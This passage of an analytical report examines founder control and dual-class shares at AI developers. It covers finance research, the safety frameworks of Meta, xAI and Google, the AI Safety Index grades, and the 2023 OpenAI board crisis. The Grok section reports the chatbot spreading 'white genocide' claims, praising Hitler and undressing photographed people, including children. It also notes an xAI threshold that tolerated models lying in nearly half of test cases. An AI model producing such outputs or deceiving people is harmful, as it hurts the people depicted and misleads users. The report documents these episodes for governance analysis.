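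The economic stake may matter more than the votes. Adams and Ferreira point out that the only result in the Gompers study to hold under every method tried was that companies were worth more when insiders owned more of the economic rights. This suggests that holding 82% of the votes with a 42% stake differs from holding 50% of the votes with a 13% stake, even though the gap between votes and stake is similar, and by that reasoning Anthropic's investors have more to worry about than SpaceX's.

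Later work found that the answer depends on the company's age. Cremers and colleagues matched dual-class companies that listed between 1980 and 2019 with similar single-class companies. At the end of their listing year, the dual-class companies' average Q was 14% higher. The premium then shrank and became a discount after seven to nine years.

Two details support the combined theory. The early premium was concentrated in companies with relatively young founders in senior posts, whose vision is presumably still incomplete. Adams and Ferreira put the dividing line at age 49. They also report that the average wedge in these companies widened from 15 to 23 points over the first eight years, and that the later discount was concentrated in companies whose wedge had grown. Musk was well past 49 when SpaceX listed, while Dario Amodei is in his early forties.

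Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely found a similar pattern in 2019, in data on 920 dual-class companies from 1971 to 2015. Young dual-class companies were worth about 9% more than comparable single-class companies, but as they aged, their profit margins, productivity and innovation declined relative to those companies. Share prices rose by about 3.5% when young companies switched to dual-class shares, but fell when mature companies did. When mature companies gave up their dual-class shares, their share prices rose by 4.4%.

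The first few years after listing also look good for investors in dual-class technology companies. Lichtenberg reports figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology listings from 1980 onwards. In the three years after listing, the dual-class companies outperformed similar stocks by about 19 percentage points, while the others underperformed by 2.4 points.

If the pattern holds for AI companies, founder control should still be an asset at Anthropic and SpaceX, which listed this year, and a burden at Meta and Alphabet. Defenders of Zuckerberg could reasonably object that AI has given Meta a new and unfinished project, so the time since its 2012 listing means little. SpaceX raises the opposite problem, because it was already 24 years old when it listed. These studies count from the listing, so they can't show whether a founder's special insight fades from that date or from the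 company's founding.

### Which companies get founder control

All of these comparisons are subject to selection bias, because whatever leads a company to adopt dual-class shares may also affect its value and how long its leader stays.

In an invented example, extra votes have no effect. Half of founders are exceptional and run companies with a Q of 4, and the rest are ordinary and run companies with a Q of 2. Investors let 80% of the exceptional founders have extra votes but only 20% of the ordinary ones. The average dual-class company then has a Q of 3.6 (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2), and the average single-class company has a Q of 2.4. A researcher would find a 50% premium for dual-class companies, even though the extra votes did not cause it. If the exceptional founders' advantage wore off over time, the premium would fade too, as it does in the real data.

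Researchers usually respond by matching each dual-class company with a single-class company of similar size, age and industry, so that those traits can't explain the difference. But in the example, exceptional and ordinary founders might run companies of the same size in the same industry. Matching would not remove the false premium, because nobody recorded the trait that caused it. Databases rarely include a founder's talent, ambition or bargaining power.

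Aran and colleagues calculated that unrecorded differences would have to be about 3.5 times as influential as the recorded ones to overturn their result on performance and dismissal. That is fairly reassuring, though the recorded traits might be poor indicators of the ones that matter. Selection can also hide a real effect. If investors agree to extra votes mainly for founders who seem willing to step aside when things go badly, those founders will not look entrenched, but extra votes might still entrench the next founder who gets them.

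Bargaining power probably does affect whether founders keep control. Reena Aggarwal and colleagues found in 2022 that founders were more likely to keep it when private capital was plentiful, since they could put off listing until investors accepted their terms. They tested this using cloud computing, which after 2006 sharply reduced what software companies had to spend on equipment. Those companies became more likely to list with founder control. Anthropic had an unusually strong bargaining position by this measure, having raised $65 billion privately in May 2026, six months before it listed. Its founders' votes may therefore reflect how badly investors wanted the shares rather than what they thought about safety.

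A better test would impose or remove dual-class shares regardless of what companies wanted. Belgium came close to such a test in the 1930s, when dual-class companies made up half the value of its stock exchange. The exchange began marking them with asterisks, and parliament abolished the structure in 1934. Moortgat and colleagues (2025) found that share prices fell slightly at abolition for companies that had been dual-class from the start. Among companies that had adopted the structure later, prices fell when the asterisks appeared and rose at abolition.

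This result fits the idea that founder control helps some companies and harms others, and it doesn't depend on companies' own choices in the same way. But Adams and Ferreira caution that many share prices move together around a new law, which makes such results look more certain than they are. Pre-war Belgian industrial companies are also very different from AI laboratories.

### Putting an end date on control

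If founder control helps a company at first but harms it later, the obvious remedy is a sunset. Cremers and colleagues found that only about 20% of companies with dual-class shares gave them up voluntarily within ten years of listing, and that the rate eventually fell as companies aged. They conclude that their evidence supports having outside shareholders vote seven years after listing on whether to keep the structure, which is close to what CII wants.

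About two-thirds of the dual-class companies that Kim and Michaely studied had a sunset. Most of these sunsets were weak because they took effect only when the controller sold or transferred shares, which let the controller decide when, or whether, to trigger them. Kim and Michaely suggest rules that a controller cannot avoid, such as an age limit or regular votes by the other shareholders. Aggarwal and colleagues report that founder-controlled companies are less likely than other dual-class companies to accept sunsets based on time or ownership, so the companies that do accept them are probably the ones that need them least.

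Aran and colleagues doubt that sunsets deserve so much attention, because most chief executives of dual-class companies left long before any sunset would have taken effect. This is a fair point about the chief executive's job, but it is weaker about control, because a founder can give up that job and keep the votes, as Page and Brin have done at Alphabet. Green became chair of Lyft's board when he stepped down as chief executive. A successor who knows the founder can still replace the board may not feel free to change much.

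Sunset research also assumes that ordinary shareholders should get the votes when a founder loses them. That makes sense if the aim is to protect shareholders, but it improves safety only if shareholders would be more careful than the founder. The argument for mission guardians is based on the belief that shareholders would often be less careful. A sunset that passed the votes to a body like the LTBT would avoid this problem, but would make the choice of trustees even more important.

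Chemmanur and Jiao proposed another design, in which a founder's extra votes shrink if the company keeps underperforming. An AI company could in principle tie the reduction to safety instead, for example to an outside evaluator's finding that it had broken its own safety framework. The founder would keep full control as long as the company kept its safety promises. It would be hard to find an evaluator whom both the founder and the investors trusted with that much power.

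### Harm to people who own no shares

The most serious limitation of this research is that it measures shareholder value and length of tenure, while the danger from AI falls largely on people outside the company. One founder might delay a model for three months and reduce the company's value by $10 billion, and another might spend $10 billion on a vanity project. In a study of share prices, both count as the same cost of founder control. If a founder overrides worried staff to release a dangerous model and the shares go up, that counts as a success.

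Share prices do reflect some harm to outsiders, because companies expect to pay fines and damages. But shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so a disaster that cost the public many times what the company was worth would affect the share price only up to that limit, and only if investors had expected it.

Direct evidence on harm is scarce. Adams and Ferreira write that "few papers go beyond examining valuation". Those they describe cover boards, debt, financial reporting and shareholder activism, not pollution, product safety or the treatment of workers. The social responsibility study by Wernicke and colleagues measured the influence of chief executives, not of share structure.

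The research on reporting is the most relevant to safety, because it concerns whether protected leaders are more honest about problems. Some of it is encouraging. Dayani (2026) found that dual-class companies gave investors more voluntary guidance about their earnings, especially when the news was bad. Palas and Solomon (2022) found that these companies' financial reporting was of higher quality. A leader who doesn't fear dismissal may find it easier to admit that something has gone wrong. But a company's accounts are subject to audits and securities law, while its description of a model's dangers is not yet subject to comparable checks.

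Research on boards is less encouraging. Baran and Forst (2015) studied 189 dual-class companies and found that those with larger wedges had less independent and less experienced boards, with more employees and family members. Adams and Ferreira found no meaningful difference between the boards of dual-class and ordinary companies in a newer and larger sample, but they did not examine the size of the wedge. The older result may therefore be more relevant to companies with wedges of 40 points or more.

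The findings on dismissal suggest that founder control may not protect a safety mission. At most dual-class companies, extra votes did not save chief executives from the consequences of poor financial results. A careful founder whose delays hurt the share price for several years could still be forced out, while a careless one whose products sold well would probably stay. Founders with an outright majority of votes, such as Musk and Zuckerberg, are much better protected from investors. They could use that protection to hold back a dangerous model at great expense, but their shareholders could not make them do so.

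## How founder-controlled AI developers have handled safety

Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet were under founder control before Anthropic listed. All three have made promises about dangerous AI and have since changed some of them. It is harder to establish whether the founders' voting power led to those changes, since a chief executive without special shares might have done the same.

### Meta's two frameworks

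Meta published its first safety framework in February 2025. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a replacement in April 2026, alongside a safety report on a new model called Muse Spark. The original, Meta (2025), differs from its successor, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on several points:

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If a model reaches the "critical" level | "Stop development" until Meta finds adequate safeguards | "Develop with Mitigations", and only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |
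| If a model reaches the "high" level | "Do not release"; first reduce the risk to moderate | "Deploy with mitigations" that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control over AI |
| Who approves a release | "A leadership team" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Publishing model weights | Meta intends to keep releasing models openly | Open release is one option among several |

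The practical difference is smaller than the much weaker-sounding new wording implies. The old version also let Meta resume development once it had safeguards, and the new one still forbids releasing a high-risk model without them. Some triggers are now stricter. A model used to count as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack, but now it counts if further development could "substantially contribute" to one. Meta also promises a report on the risks of each major release.

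The main loss is clarity, because outsiders can tell whether a company has stopped, but Meta decides for itself which risks are acceptable. Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, listed Meta among the companies that had retreated from promises to pause.

Meta's new framework gives most of the power to the Chief AI Officer, a post Zuckerberg created in 2025 for Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. One passage lets either the Chief AI Officer or the Director approve a model, but another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval, and the Director works under that officer. Zuckerberg can replace both officials. The board oversees compliance but has no vote on releases. Under a planned procedure, employees would report breaches to an internal governance team and to the same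 two officials, so they could end up reporting a decision to the person who made it.

Zuckerberg has also changed course on publishing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards, and the company cannot recall them. In July 2024 he argued in an essay that open release would make AI safer. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", and Meta then launched Muse Spark without publishing its weights. Meta may have done this out of caution, but keeping the weights private also stops competitors from copying an expensive model. The decision is therefore weak evidence about Zuckerberg's values, but it shows how easily Meta can drop a policy he had championed.

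### What Meta's other shareholders wanted

All ten shareholder proposals at Meta's annual meeting in May 2026 failed. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives only the total votes, but Zuckerberg's holdings are public, so other shareholders' votes can be estimated. The proposal for a report on Meta's use of data in AI received about 504 million votes in favour and 4,447 million against. If Zuckerberg cast all of his 3,419 million votes against it, other shareholders cast about 1,028 million against, and 33% of their votes were in favour.

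| Proposal | Support among all votes | Estimated support among other shareholders' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Change the dual-class share structure | 26% | 85% |
| Publish voting results by share class | 20% | 65% |
| Report on the use of data in AI | 10% | 33% |
| Assess data protection in AI chatbots | 7% | 21% |
| Report on tying executives' pay to child safety | 3% | 11% |

Zuckerberg's votes defeated the first two proposals, but the two on AI would have failed even without his votes. Ending his control would therefore have given other shareholders more power but, on this evidence, would not have made Meta more careful with AI. By the same calculation, other shareholders appear to have withheld about 55% of their votes from one director, John Elkann, who kept his seat.

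These votes are a limited test of investors' views on safety. Judging by their titles, none of the ten proposals dealt with catastrophic risk from AI. The data proposal concerned the unethical or improper use of outside data, such as personal information and copyrighted work. Meta's board called the report it requested unnecessary, saying the company already reviewed such risks.

### Grok and its owner

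Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. He registered xAI in Nevada the same month. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company became a benefit corporation that April, with a commitment to a "material positive impact on society and the environment", and quietly gave up that status in May 2024. A year later, it still described itself as a benefit corporation in a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission.

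Unlike OpenAI, xAI had nobody responsible for protecting its mission who could object when it dropped its public benefit purpose, and the press did not report the change for more than a year. A company's owners can drop such a purpose whenever they want if nobody else defends it.

xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025, missed its own three-month deadline for revising it, and finished in August. The August version set numerical limits, which reviewers often want from other companies. One limit allowed xAI to release a model that lied in just under half of the cases in a test of honesty under pressure. Numbers make a promise easier to check, but this one demanded little.

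More fundamentally, the institute's reviewers found no procedure linking a breach of the limits to a decision about release. They called the thresholds "effectively non-binding" and found no defined decision-maker or oversight body. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by contrast, lists xAI among twelve companies whose policies include something on accountability, but a checklist of topics can make policies of very different strength look alike.

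xAI's chatbot, Grok, posts replies on Musk's social network, X, so some of its failures have been public. In May 2025 it began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, promised closer monitoring and began publishing those instructions. In July, after another change encouraged it to be less politically correct, Grok praised Hitler. xAI apologised and removed the change. Within days xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, but it did not publish a safety report on the model until August.

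The most harmful episode began in late December 2025, when X users found that Grok would digitally undress people in photographs, including children. X first limited the feature to paying customers. In mid-January, with regulators in several countries investigating and Indonesia and Malaysia blocking Grok, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. CNN reported that Musk had long objected to "over-censoring" Grok and that three members of xAI's small safety team had recently left. CNN relied partly on an unnamed source, but its report fits the order of events, since xAI tightened its rules only after a public outcry or official action.

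SpaceX bought xAI less than three weeks later, in an all-share deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion. Musk controlled both companies, so the sale did not give anyone else authority over Grok. SpaceX's later listing brought in public shareholders, but they own the rocket and AI businesses together and cannot vote on them separately.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders sought limits on Google's control from the time it bought the London start-up in 2014, for a reported £400 million. As conditions of the sale, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman got Google to agree to create an ethics board and not to put their technology to military use. They then spent years seeking a separate legal structure for DeepMind. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had proposed something like a nonprofit because they believed no single company should control such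 powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year and kept oversight of DeepMind's work with a group made up mostly of Google executives.

Alphabet's objection to independence for DeepMind was understandable. It had been covering DeepMind's losses, which were about £470 million in 2018 alone, and would have had to pay for research it no longer controlled. Page and Brin had left their executive jobs in 2019 but still had enough votes to decide the matter. The safety plans of a subsidiary's founders can therefore depend on the votes of the parent company's founders.

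In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, which tied DeepMind more closely to Google's products. The failed plan might have created an internal body that could halt a release independently of Google's executives. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company, but the Future of Life Institute says it remains unclear which internal body could halt a release without those executives.

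### The promise not to build weapons

Google made its best-known AI promise under pressure from its staff. In 2017 it joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract. It then published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

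In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. Google also lacked some government certifications the contract required, so it might have lost anyway.

Google removed the pledge in February 2025. In a blog post explaining the new principles, Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Google now promised human oversight and respect for international law, but no longer ruled out weapons or surveillance. Hassabis had helped obtain the ban on military use in 2014, but he publicly backed the removal of this similar pledge. Google has since pursued military work, as have its main rivals.

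Page and Brin had the votes to protect the pledge at both dates, and Pichai ran Google throughout, so neither a change of leader nor a change in share structure easily explains the reversal. Competition for government contracts had grown, politics had shifted, and staff had less leverage. Google dismissed about 50 people in 2024 after protests over a contract with the Israeli government. Hassabis may also have sincerely come to think that democracies needed the technology. Founder control would have allowed Google to keep the pledge even if it lost money by doing so, but did not require it to.

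### Caution that investors might have resisted

Google's withdrawal from the competition for the $10 billion contract is the closest documented case of founder control protecting a cautious decision about AI. Investors could not have forced Google to compete again, although there is no sign that any tried.

Clearer examples come from outside AI. In 2010 Google stopped censoring its search results in China and gave up most of its search business there. Press reports at the time described Brin, who was born in the Soviet Union, as the main advocate of leaving. In November 2017, after revelations about Russian interference on Facebook, Zuckerberg told investors that spending on security would significantly reduce profits. In July 2018 the company forecast slower growth and rising costs, and its shares fell 19% in a day. A chief executive whom shareholders could dismiss might have found it harder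 to continue that spending.

Founders have also used their influence to speed things up. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Google had a capable chatbot that it would not release widely, partly because of the risk to its reputation. The New York Times reported that Page and Brin came back after ChatGPT's release to help plan Google's response. In a 2025 memo, Brin urged staff working on Gemini, Google's main family of models, to stop building "nanny products" full of filters. Pichai, a professional manager, had led Google during the cautious period, while the founders supported moving faster.

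### How the grades are made

The most detailed comparison of these companies is the AI Safety Index. For the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected public evidence and survey answers up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best on a scale from A (worth 4) to F (worth 0). The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the six areas.

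| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |

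The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades because they show that Google only just earned its C and that xAI narrowly missed a D−, which starts at 0.7. All categories are weighted equally, so a company's plans for controlling AI more capable than people count as much as its openness with information.

Openness affects the other areas too. The institute admits that it often cannot distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little, and it has to assume that official reports are true. This hurts xAI in particular, which for the first time did not return the survey. The institute also has its own views, and one indicator rewards companies for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence that the institute organised. Another rewards them for answering its survey.

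A company's practice can also be worse than its policy. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored 4.7 out of 10, not far behind OpenAI's 5.4 and Anthropic's 5.7, but reviewers marked Meta down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other cases.

A bigger problem for comparing leaders with structures is that one of the index's indicators grades legal structure. Anthropic and OpenAI can earn credit there just for having a mission guardian, so their higher grades are not independent evidence that guardians improve safety. But this flaw does not explain the ranking, which stays the same when the whole governance area is removed. The remaining letter grades average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI, 2.0 for Google, 1.0 for Meta and 0.5 for xAI.

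Anthropic retreated from its promise to pause, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the reviewers' finding that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped such commitments. The retreat therefore included companies with and without mission guardians.

### Why five companies are too few

The grades are weak evidence that founder control is bad for safety. The three founder-controlled companies, Meta, Google and xAI, average 1.33, while the other two, Anthropic and OpenAI, average 2.47. But even if founder control had no bearing on the grades, Anthropic and OpenAI would take the top two places one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two companies from five. The 1.14-point gap between the groups is also smaller than the gap between Google and xAI.

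The result also depends on how one classifies Anthropic, whose founders now hold a majority of general votes. Counting it as founder-controlled raises that group's average to 1.66 and leaves OpenAI, at 2.28, as the only company in the other group, which cuts the gap almost in half. Anthropic's grade dates from before its listing, so the next few editions may provide more evidence about founder control there.

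Rankings have also changed while control stayed the same. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth in the previous edition. By July 2026, Meta was fourth and xAI seventh, although Zuckerberg and Musk were still in charge. The reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had changed after a leadership reshuffle. California's SB 53 had also taken effect. Both companies have since released newer models (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*), so the July ranking may be out of date.

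To separate the effects of founder control from those of founders' values, researchers would have to compare otherwise similar companies with careful and careless founders, some of each in control and some not. The real companies differ in too many other ways. Alphabet and Meta, for example, have large advertising businesses to protect.

Nobody has a good measure of a founder's values that is independent of the company's record. Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade and supported SB 1047, a California safety bill that much of the industry opposed in 2024. His public statements would place him among the more cautious founders, but xAI's record would place him among the least cautious. Inferring his values from that record and then using them to explain it would be circular.

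## Whether a board can remove or overrule a chief executive

Shareholders can't outvote Musk or Zuckerberg, but OpenAI's directors had a clear legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, and in November 2023 they did. Four days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. This is the best-documented case of overseers at a frontier AI company using their strongest power.

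### The board's rights and its plan

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it moved its operations into a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's directors kept full control. They chose their own successors and apparently had no duty except to the mission. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" (Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*). Microsoft still committed up to $13 billion and held 49% of the subsidiary. By late 2023 investors valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion, according to TIME.

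Three of the board's six members worked for the company: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three who did not were Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive.

Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. In a sworn deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a LessWrong user posted as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had waited until several departures left a board on which most directors were not "obviously friendly" with Altman. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to them, as a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them.

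### Five days in November

At noon on Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft had only a few minutes' notice. Brockman, who was removed as board chair, quit the company. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more staff had left by that evening, including Jakub Pachocki, who is now OpenAI's chief scientist.

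On Saturday, two OpenAI investors, Microsoft and Thrive Capital, pressed the board to reinstate Altman. In a meeting after the dismissal, executives warned the directors that OpenAI would not survive without him. According to Sutskever's testimony, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever could imagine this being true in extreme circumstances, but did not think it was true in this case.

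That weekend, the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of both companies, but the talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever opposed the merger and remembered his colleagues as "a lot more supportive". Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner has publicly disputed his account.

On Sunday the board told staff that removing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". By then Murati was trying to bring him back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman, Brockman and their colleagues would join it to run a new AI research team.

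That offer gave OpenAI's staff another place to work. On Monday about 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Even Shear threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

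The board gave way on Tuesday, and Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings, and Altman rejoined the board the following March. Months before the crisis, Altman had said that the board's power to fire him was important. According to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*, he later said on a podcast that the board could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure.

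### A breakdown in trust

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust. Bret Taylor, the new chair, said that concerns about product safety or security had not caused the dismissal, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). The directors who commissioned the review owed their seats to the deal that restored Altman. That is a reason to want the full report, but not to assume that the review was wrong.

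Former directors and executives gave a fuller account under oath at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026. Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Murati said Altman told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Sutskever called his conduct "not conducive to safe AGI" (AI with broadly human-level abilities) (Republic World, *OpenAI Showdown*). Altman denied being dishonest.

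The explanations for Altman's dismissal based on trust and on safety overlap, because a board that depends on the chief executive for information can't oversee safety if it doesn't believe him. The directors learned of ChatGPT's launch only after it happened. McCauley testified that the board doubted what Altman told it at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Directors could therefore have dismissed him for the sake of safety without thinking any particular model was dangerous.

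The evidence for more specific safety complaints is weaker. Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely said it didn't need one. Sutskever's memo covered the same dispute, but he admitted in his deposition that his information came second-hand from Murati. He didn't know whether the review had taken place.

An advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Musk had sued over whether OpenAI abandoned its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right to fire Altman.

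### The ice cream precedent

Critics usually complain that mission guardians will do too little, because investors, founders and staff will pressure them into giving way. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much. Investors can't dismiss them, and it is hard to reward them for advancing a mission as vague as benefiting humanity. Guardians may therefore take a stand that both harms investors and defeats its own purpose, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Harm to investors alone would not count as failure, since guardians exist partly to put the mission before profit.

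Their first example is Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker known for its progressive politics. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and, as part of the deal, agreed to an 11-member board with nine independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors were primarily responsible for the company's social mission and brand integrity. Unilever controlled its finances and operations and appointed its chief executive.

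The two sides kept their disagreements private for two decades. The independent directors say that in 2008 they persuaded Unilever to keep open a Vermont factory whose closure they thought would devastate the local economy.

In July 2021 the board of Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in territory that Israel has occupied since 1967. The company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. Israeli law forbids sellers from discriminating between customers by location, so leaving the occupied territory probably meant leaving Israel too. The chief executive added a line to the announcement promising to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the board publicly disowned it.

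At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. The licensee and some of Unilever's investors sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with the licensee by giving him the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the occupied territory under its Hebrew and Arabic names. He had needed Ben & Jerry's consent to renew his licence, so the directors' decision left him in a stronger position.

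The independent directors sued Unilever in 2022 and again in 2024. Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025, and their new parent, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, imposed a term limit that disqualified the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. Mittal and her former colleagues have challenged these changes in court.

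### How well the comparison holds

| | Ben & Jerry's | OpenAI in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What the guardians controlled | The social mission and brand, but not the chief executive's job | The whole company, including the chief executive's job |
| What they tried to do | End sales in occupied territory | Replace the chief executive |
| Who defeated them | The owner, by giving away the rights | Staff and investors, by threatening to empty the company |
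| Cost to investors | A fall of almost $10 billion in Unilever's value, partly for other reasons | A near-collapse, but no obvious lasting loss |
| Result for the mission, as the guardians saw it | The sales they opposed became permanent | Altman stayed, while they and several safety-minded researchers left |

The harm to investors is less certain than Fried and Reiter's summary implies. Unilever published disappointing results at about the time of the boycott announcement, so it is hard to say how much of the fall in its share price the boycott caused. OpenAI's investors came close to disaster but had done very well by May 2026, when the company's valuation had reached $852 billion.

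The harm to the mission is clearest at Ben & Jerry's, but even its directors won concessions. In their 2022 settlement, Unilever agreed to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups and to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. Disagreements over these promises led to the second lawsuit.

The failed dismissal of Altman probably weakened safety at OpenAI, but nobody can say by how much. The harm came from the loss of directors and staff, since Altman would presumably have stayed in charge if the board had never acted. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the same kind of safety experience. But growing commercial pressure might have driven out safety staff and broken up their teams even without a crisis, and Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company.

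Two cases are also a small sample, and failures are easier to notice than successes. If the factory story is accurate, the Ben & Jerry's guardians once got what they wanted without a public fight, and other such cases may never have become public. There is also a risk of holding guardians to a test they can't pass, by faulting them for doing too little if they keep quiet and too much if they act and lose. Fried also has some involvement in the subject, as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

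*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, draws the opposite lesson from the same Ben & Jerry's case. It argues that a subsidiary with a social purpose is dangerously exposed to a parent company that nobody can restrain. On this reading, the Ben & Jerry's directors had too little power. But OpenAI's directors had full formal power and still lost, so stronger legal rights alone would not have been enough for them.

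OpenAI's 2023 removal of Sam Altman might have lasted if the board had handled it better. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the removal, found that the board had acted in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, investigating fully or giving Altman a chance to respond. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who voted to remove him, called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Sutskever had not checked Mira Murati's claims with the people she named, and had expected staff to have no strong feelings either way. The board also chose an interim leader who soon campaigned for Altman's return.

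Some of these mistakes, however, followed from the board's position. The directors acted in secret because Sutskever feared that Altman would stop them if he had warning. Consulting investors and senior staff first would probably have alerted him. Even a more experienced board would have had to either risk alerting Altman or surprise the people whose support it needed.

Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened with ordinary directors answerable to investors. That is plausible, but such directors might also have kept a chief executive they distrusted on safety as long as the company was thriving. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, quotes Fried as saying he doesn't claim the OpenAI directors "did the wrong thing", only that the result was the opposite of what they wanted.

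### The veto that staff hold

OpenAI's employees had no vote on who ran the company, but they had power because they could leave together. An AI laboratory can replace one researcher, but if it loses nine-tenths of its staff, it has little left except computers and model weights that few people know how to use.

A threat by employees to leave if the board removes the chief executive can spread well beyond the people who most want to make it. In a hypothetical company of 100 employees, 30 would follow the chief executive anywhere, another 30 would leave if at least 30 colleagues were going, and the last 40 would leave if at least half the company was. When the first 30 leave, the second 30 join them, which brings the total to 60, and the rest then follow. If one of the first 30 stays, only 29 people leave. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of tipping in 1978.

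As in the example, Campbell signed the letter although she worked on safety. She testified, according to Sarkari Forms, that she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to be devoted to safety. Sutskever said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. So the 700 signatures did not mean that everyone who signed thought Altman was honest, or even that all of them would have left. The directors could not easily find out how many were bluffing without risking the company.

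Many employees also had a financial reason to sign, because a collapse could have wiped out their valuable equity. But equity doesn't explain everyone's decisions. TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai*, which appears to copy a news report on unsealed court evidence, puts Sutskever's vested shares at $4 billion. If that is right, he voted to remove Altman despite a strong financial reason not to. He testified that in the days after the vote he was not worried about losing his equity.

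Staff can also use this power in favour of caution, as Google's employees did over Project Maven in 2018. If investors tried to force out a chief executive for delaying a dangerous model, a similar letter might help keep the delay in place. How employees use this power depends on what they want. Equity makes them more sensitive to the company's value, while hiring people who care about its mission has the opposite effect. Whatever they want, their threat to leave is stronger if a rival is willing to hire them all at once.

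### Making a dismissal hold

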